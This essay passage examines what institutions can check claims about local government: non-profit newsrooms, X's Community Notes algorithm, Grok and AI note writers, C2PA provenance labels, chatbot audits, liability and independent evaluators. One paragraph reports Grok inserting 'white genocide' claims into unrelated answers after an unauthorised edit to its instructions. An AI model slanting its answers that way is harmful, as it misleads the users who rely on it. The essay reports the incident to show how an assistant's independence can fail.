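Non-profit and publicly funded newsrooms come closest to the old arrangement, because they send people to see what happened. City Bureau, a non-profit newsroom in Chicago, trains and pays residents to take notes at public meetings, and groups in other American cities have joined its Documenters programme. In Britain, the BBC pays for about 165 reporters who work for local publishers and cover councils. Ryan lists the CT Mirror in Connecticut and the San José Spotlight among the newsrooms that have signed up to publish yes-or-no "fact briefs" through a project called Gigafact. A fact brief on the water lease would settle Beth's question if its writer had seen the contract.

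These newsrooms can be as competent as a newspaper, and their reporting can have serious consequences for officials, since corruption prosecutions rose in districts where a non-profit outlet opened. Their independence depends on who funds them. In July 2025 Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, after many Republicans accused NPR and the television network PBS of liberal bias. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had distributed federal money to local stations, then shut down.

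The danger is greatest when reporters cover whoever funds them. Members of Congress care how NPR covers Congress, but few of them care how a local station covers Beth's county board. The BBC's scheme avoids this because no council pays for the reporter who covers it. A newsroom funded by the county board or the water company would be much less useful to Beth, even if its staff were good.

The main obstacle is geographic coverage. New outlets have been slow to reach rural areas, and a county that could not support a newspaper will probably struggle to support a non-profit outlet.

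### Notes that both sides find helpful

Social media companies have turned to their own users to check posts. X, formerly Twitter, runs the largest such programme, Community Notes. Users who enrol as contributors can propose a short note on a post they think misleading, and other contributors rate the note. X shows it to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could attach notes to whatever it disliked.

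Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main part of the algorithm. It predicts how contributor u will rate note n, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the contributor usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term represents viewpoint. The algorithm uses past ratings to give every contributor and note a position f on a scale, and the product of their positions is positive when the two are on the same side. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its good ratings and i_n stays low. To appear, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further tests.

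The algorithm also holds back notes that few people have rated. In effect, it starts each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. A note whose real ratings average 0.5, after subtracting what the other terms explain, needs 36 of them to reach 0.40, and a note averaging 0.6 needs 18. A second model, which X added in late 2025, can approve some notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte estimates that a third of the unpublished notes that pass the main model's other tests would also reach 0.40 if later ratings were as good as the early ones. However, 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings after their first day.

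The notes seem accurate, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the programme at X, cites a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject because contributors can draw on a great deal of published research. In principle, the rule can also let errors through, since both sides will approve a note that repeats a mistake they share.

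X publishes only about 9% of the Community Notes that contributors propose, on average 26 hours after the post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a post's first helpful note took a median of 15.3 hours but a mean of 65.7, because some notes take many days. By the time a note appears, a post has typically had about 80% of the attention it will get. X can also withdraw a note if later ratings are worse, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the proportion of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, and suggested that contributors may give up when readers never see their work.

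Meta adopted X's Community Notes algorithm in the United States when it stopped paying fact-checkers there. In September 2026 it announced that 1.4 million contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026) calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. Meta also says it now labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers did. But Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked up posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in New York's mayoral election, and more labels on other subjects do not make up for missing these.

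### How the notes measure up

Community Notes does best at keeping a public record of its decisions. X publishes the code, the notes and every rating, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* re-ran the algorithm on this data and got the same status for 99.8% of notes. No newspaper has let outsiders examine its decisions in this way. Meta had not released comparable data for its own Community Notes programme by March 2026, when the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, assessed it.

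A note also penalises the writer of a misleading post. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by 46% in one study and 62% in another, and doubled the odds that the writer would delete the post. Meta's penalty is lighter than it was under the old fact-checking programme, because a note does not reduce how widely Meta distributes the post.

Independence is more doubtful. Nobody pays the raters to favour anyone, but in simulations a coordinated 5–20% of them could keep chosen notes from appearing. The algorithm also has to identify the right division to bridge. An expert told the Oversight Board that if contributors in some country rated notes mainly according to which soccer star they supported, the algorithm would bridge that division instead. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, two majority groups could also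 agree on a harmful note about a minority that both dislike.

The greatest weakness of community notes is coverage. During the 2024 riots after a stabbing attack in Southport, England, only one of the 1,060 posts by five prominent accounts that had spread false information received a note. Small communities have too few raters. *Community Notes* (2025) found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had none rated helpful. A county is in a similar position. To get a note, a post about Beth's board would need a dozen or more contributors who care about it and usually disagree with each other, and they would need something to cite. Professional fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes cite most, so losing them would weaken the notes too.

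X also never shows a note saying that a post is accurate. If someone posted a true report of the lease and the chairman's supporters called it a lie, X would not show a note confirming the report. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found 2,981 notes saying that posts other users had questioned were accurate, none of which X could display.

### Asking a machine

Many users who doubt a post on X reply "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note, and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, usually answers within seconds. Wack and Warren collected a 10% sample of such requests from January and February 2026, covering 29,294 posts. Only 3.3% of these posts had a displayed note. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true.

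The accuracy of those verdicts is harder to establish. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, an older version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok may have been nearly as good as the professionals, but they disagreed too often to provide a firm standard for judging it. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, which a reader in Beth's position could not look up.

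The company that makes Grok also runs X, so Grok is not independent of the platform. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and its developer blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. One person can slant all of an assistant's answers by editing a few lines of its instructions, whereas someone who wanted to slant every story in a newspaper would have to persuade many reporters and editors. Readers learn of such an edit only if the answers become strange enough to notice.

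Since September 2025, X has also let developers connect AI systems that write Community Notes. A new system must first submit practice notes and pass quality tests, such as whether its links work. X then lets it write more notes a day if raters like its notes. Human contributors still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes a day has grown by 86%.

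*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the Washington think tank R Street, found that X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found the opposite in a field test of a single AI writer, with 13.1% of its notes shown compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker point out that their writer submitted notes later and so collected fewer ratings. Raters called only 1.1% of its notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI writers seem at least as careful as the average volunteer.

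Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown, according to Miller and colleagues. One company therefore runs the platform, makes the assistant that users ask and writes about half the corrections they see. Human raters are the main safeguard, and Miller and colleagues have trained the program to write notes those raters will like. That should usually favour accuracy, but if raters share a false belief, the program will learn to repeat it.

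The Community Writer would probably never examine a post about Beth's county. It drops posts that too few people have seen, because a note needs about ten ratings to appear, and it writes nothing when it cannot find adequate sources. These sensible rules mean that it works best on events that reporters have already covered. R Street found that AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact, and concluded that they still depend on human research.

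### Labels that show where a file came from

The members of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), who include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, have agreed on a way to attach a history to a photograph, video or document. The camera or editing program records details such as the device, the time and any changes. It then computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software computes the hash again to check whether the file has changed since it was signed. If the two codes match, the signature shows which device or company signed the record.

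Beth might see a video in which the chairman announces the lease, with a valid record from a television station's camera. She would have good reason to think the recording was genuine, but she would not know whether he was telling the truth, or whether the person who posted it had cut the question he was answering. A correctly labeled video can also have a false caption, as when someone presents last year's video as yesterday's.

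The system depends on whoever controls the keys. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras after a user showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. This was the right response and left a public record of the error, but owners of genuine pictures also lost their proof. Platforms must also pass the labels on to viewers. When the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI-generated video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real.

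Labels could also harm people who don't have them. Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, who fears that jurors will come to doubt evidence without a label. Some cameras that produce labels cost $9,000, so a poor witness with an ordinary phone may be less likely to be believed even when her video is genuine. Pfefferkorn thinks courts can manage with the rules they have. In a survey of more than 900 American federal judges, 98% had never dealt with a dispute over a deepfake. In court, a lawyer who knowingly submits a fake can lose his licence, and the other side has a reason to question where a recording came from. Outside court, a label will help mainly when somebody asks where the recording came from.

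### Auditing the assistants

Auditors differ from the other institutions in checking the AI assistants that pass claims on, rather than the claims themselves. Full Fact argues that AI companies should not grade their own products. Its fact-checkers score chatbots' answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether information is current, consistency, and balance on civic questions. It publishes its questions and model answers so that companies and readers can dispute grades they think are unfair. NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims, and in August 2025 it began publishing each chatbot's results by name. Poor results can now hurt a company, but only if customers or journalists pay attention.

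Even competent auditors can test too little. Full Fact asked 22 questions in its first round, and a company could improve its score by correcting those 22 answers. Auditors also need a known answer to grade against, so they can learn little about how assistants answer questions about a county board that no reporter covers.

An audit could cover such places if the companies cooperated. A developer could give an auditor a random sample of the questions people had asked about local government, with their names removed, along with the assistant's answers. The auditor could check a few hundred of the answers by looking up the minutes or calling the clerk, and publish an error rate. This would be slow and fairly expensive, but it would measure what Beth needs to know. No law or agreement now gives an auditor of news answers that kind of access.

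### Making developers pay for false statements

Courts can order a developer to pay damages, a stronger penalty than the embarrassment of a bad audit. In the United States, people can sue over false statements that harm their reputation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. She noted that ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, that the journalist had not believed the claim, and that Walters had suffered no harm from it.

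Companies can fare worse legally when a chatbot speaks about their own business. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the tribunal's reasoning, the county might have to answer for false statements about the lease if it ran an assistant on its own website. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can more easily argue that it made no promises.

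Liability would change little for Beth. A government body cannot sue for libel in the United States, so the county board would have no claim over a false report of a lease. The chairman could sue if the assistant said he had taken a bribe, but Beth has lost at most an evening of her time. The European Union's new rules on defective products, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for false beliefs.

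Larger damages would also do little to prevent careless mistakes. As with lying, the expected loss depends on the chance of exposure, which is close to zero for an error that only Beth sees.

Heavy liability could even make assistants less useful as checkers. A company that feared lawsuits might stop its assistant from repeating accusations, including true ones, against anyone rich enough to sue. In Bell, the Californian city whose officials overpaid themselves, an assistant that declined to discuss the city manager's salary would have served residents badly. To avoid this, a law could protect a company when its assistant accurately summarises a named and reputable report, and hold the company responsible when the assistant misstates one.

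### When the subject pays the checker

Credit-rating agencies show how payment can corrupt a competent checker. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and investors use these ratings to decide which bonds to buy. Until about 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began to charge the borrowers whose bonds they rated, partly because investors could easily copy ratings without paying.

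Moody's began charging borrowers first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its grades rose to match those of Moody's, and the increase was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or were of lower quality. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap.

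The consequences became serious when banks began to bundle home loans into securities. A few banks brought the agencies most of this business and could take it elsewhere if they disliked a grade. According to the official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's gave its highest rating to about thirty mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly that year. Bad models and falling house prices also contributed, but the agencies had little reason to look for problems in their models while the fees kept coming.

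Meta pays fact-checkers to check its users' posts, not Meta itself, so it gains little from a lenient verdict. But it decides what they may check for its programme, and its funding can affect whether they survive. Meta exempts politicians' speech from the programme, and over half of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed get at least half their income from one source. A fact-checker that depends on Meta also has a reason to hesitate before investigating the company.

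The Oversight Board checks Meta directly and has criticised the company even though Meta funds it. In March 2026 the board warned that Community Notes might not be able to deal with harmful misinformation and set out when Meta should keep the programme out of a country. Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it was implementing the recommendation "in part". In September it began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries, and the board asked it not to replace fact-checking there, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Buenos Aires Times (2026) calls the board "quasi-independent". It can criticise Meta freely in such advice, but it cannot make Meta follow it.

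AI developers have also recently tried giving outside evaluators inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had given six staff of METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). METR is a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto them. It compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but METR's staff are there by agreement and lack an examiner's legal powers.

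METR's first report under these terms, in November, was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration, which a checker controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's word for much of the case. The terms protect METR's conclusions better than its evidence, and they apply to the risks of AI research, not to whether an assistant gets the news right.

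### Who checks the checkers?

If Beth should believe a report only when someone reliable has checked it, she also needs a reason to think the checker is reliable. If a second institution audits the first, she needs a reason to trust the second, and so on. Either the chain stops at an authority she has to take on faith, or it never stops and she never gets a reason to believe any report.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work that the aim should be for people to trust only those who are trustworthy, not simply to trust more. People who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings trusted too much. To decide whom to trust, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that they can judge for themselves. If Beth's newspaper won back its readers' trust through a campaign, without hiring anyone, those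 readers would be worse off.

O'Neill is also wary of more auditing, the usual remedy. Targets and reports can distract professionals from their work, and an organisation can publish large amounts of data that nobody outside it can use. X's millions of published ratings help researchers, but they don't help Beth decide whether to believe one note. O'Neill prefers evidence that ordinary people can assess. A shop that lets customers return goods without question gives them such evidence, because it will lose money if the goods are bad. A news site could similarly state under each story whether its reporter attended the meeting, read the documents or relied on an announcement, and pay a fixed sum to anyone who proved the statement false.

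This doesn't remove the regress entirely, since a dishonest site could refuse to pay and Beth might never hear of it. The best reply is that checkers can check one another, just as sources of testimony can back one another up. A newspaper and its rival can each correct the other, so no final authority is necessary.

Mutual checking works only if the checkers investigate separately. Suppose three checkers each have a 40% chance of catching a false report. If they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three read the same press release and see or miss the same problems, the chance stays at 40%. At least one of them must also have contact with the event itself, because organisations that only endorse one another could all be wrong.

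The effect of competition also depends on what the rivals compete for. Credit-rating agencies competed for borrowers' business, so a strict agency risked losing customers to a lenient one. Newspapers competing for readers could gain by exposing each other's mistakes. If AI companies chose and paid their own auditors, the market would resemble the one for credit ratings. A regulator could make it more like the newspaper market by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a levy on the companies, so that an auditor wouldn't lose business over a harsh report.

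### What no candidate provides yet

No candidate yet meets the condition of coverage in a county like Beth's. Community Notes needs viewers and raters, AI fact-checkers need sources, and auditors need questions with known answers. Local newsrooms could meet it, but there are too few of them. Combining the other candidates would not help, because none of them can supply a first-hand account of the vote. One person paid to attend the board's meetings and publish what happened would probably help the county more than a better algorithm, because Community Notes, AI fact-checkers and auditors could all use the reports.

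None of these candidates makes developers face consequences for their assistants' local errors, either. Audits miss these errors, courts seldom hear of them, and a note under a post on X doesn't correct an assistant's private answer. Someone would have to collect the errors first, but a resident who notices an assistant's mistake about her county currently has no outside body to report it to.
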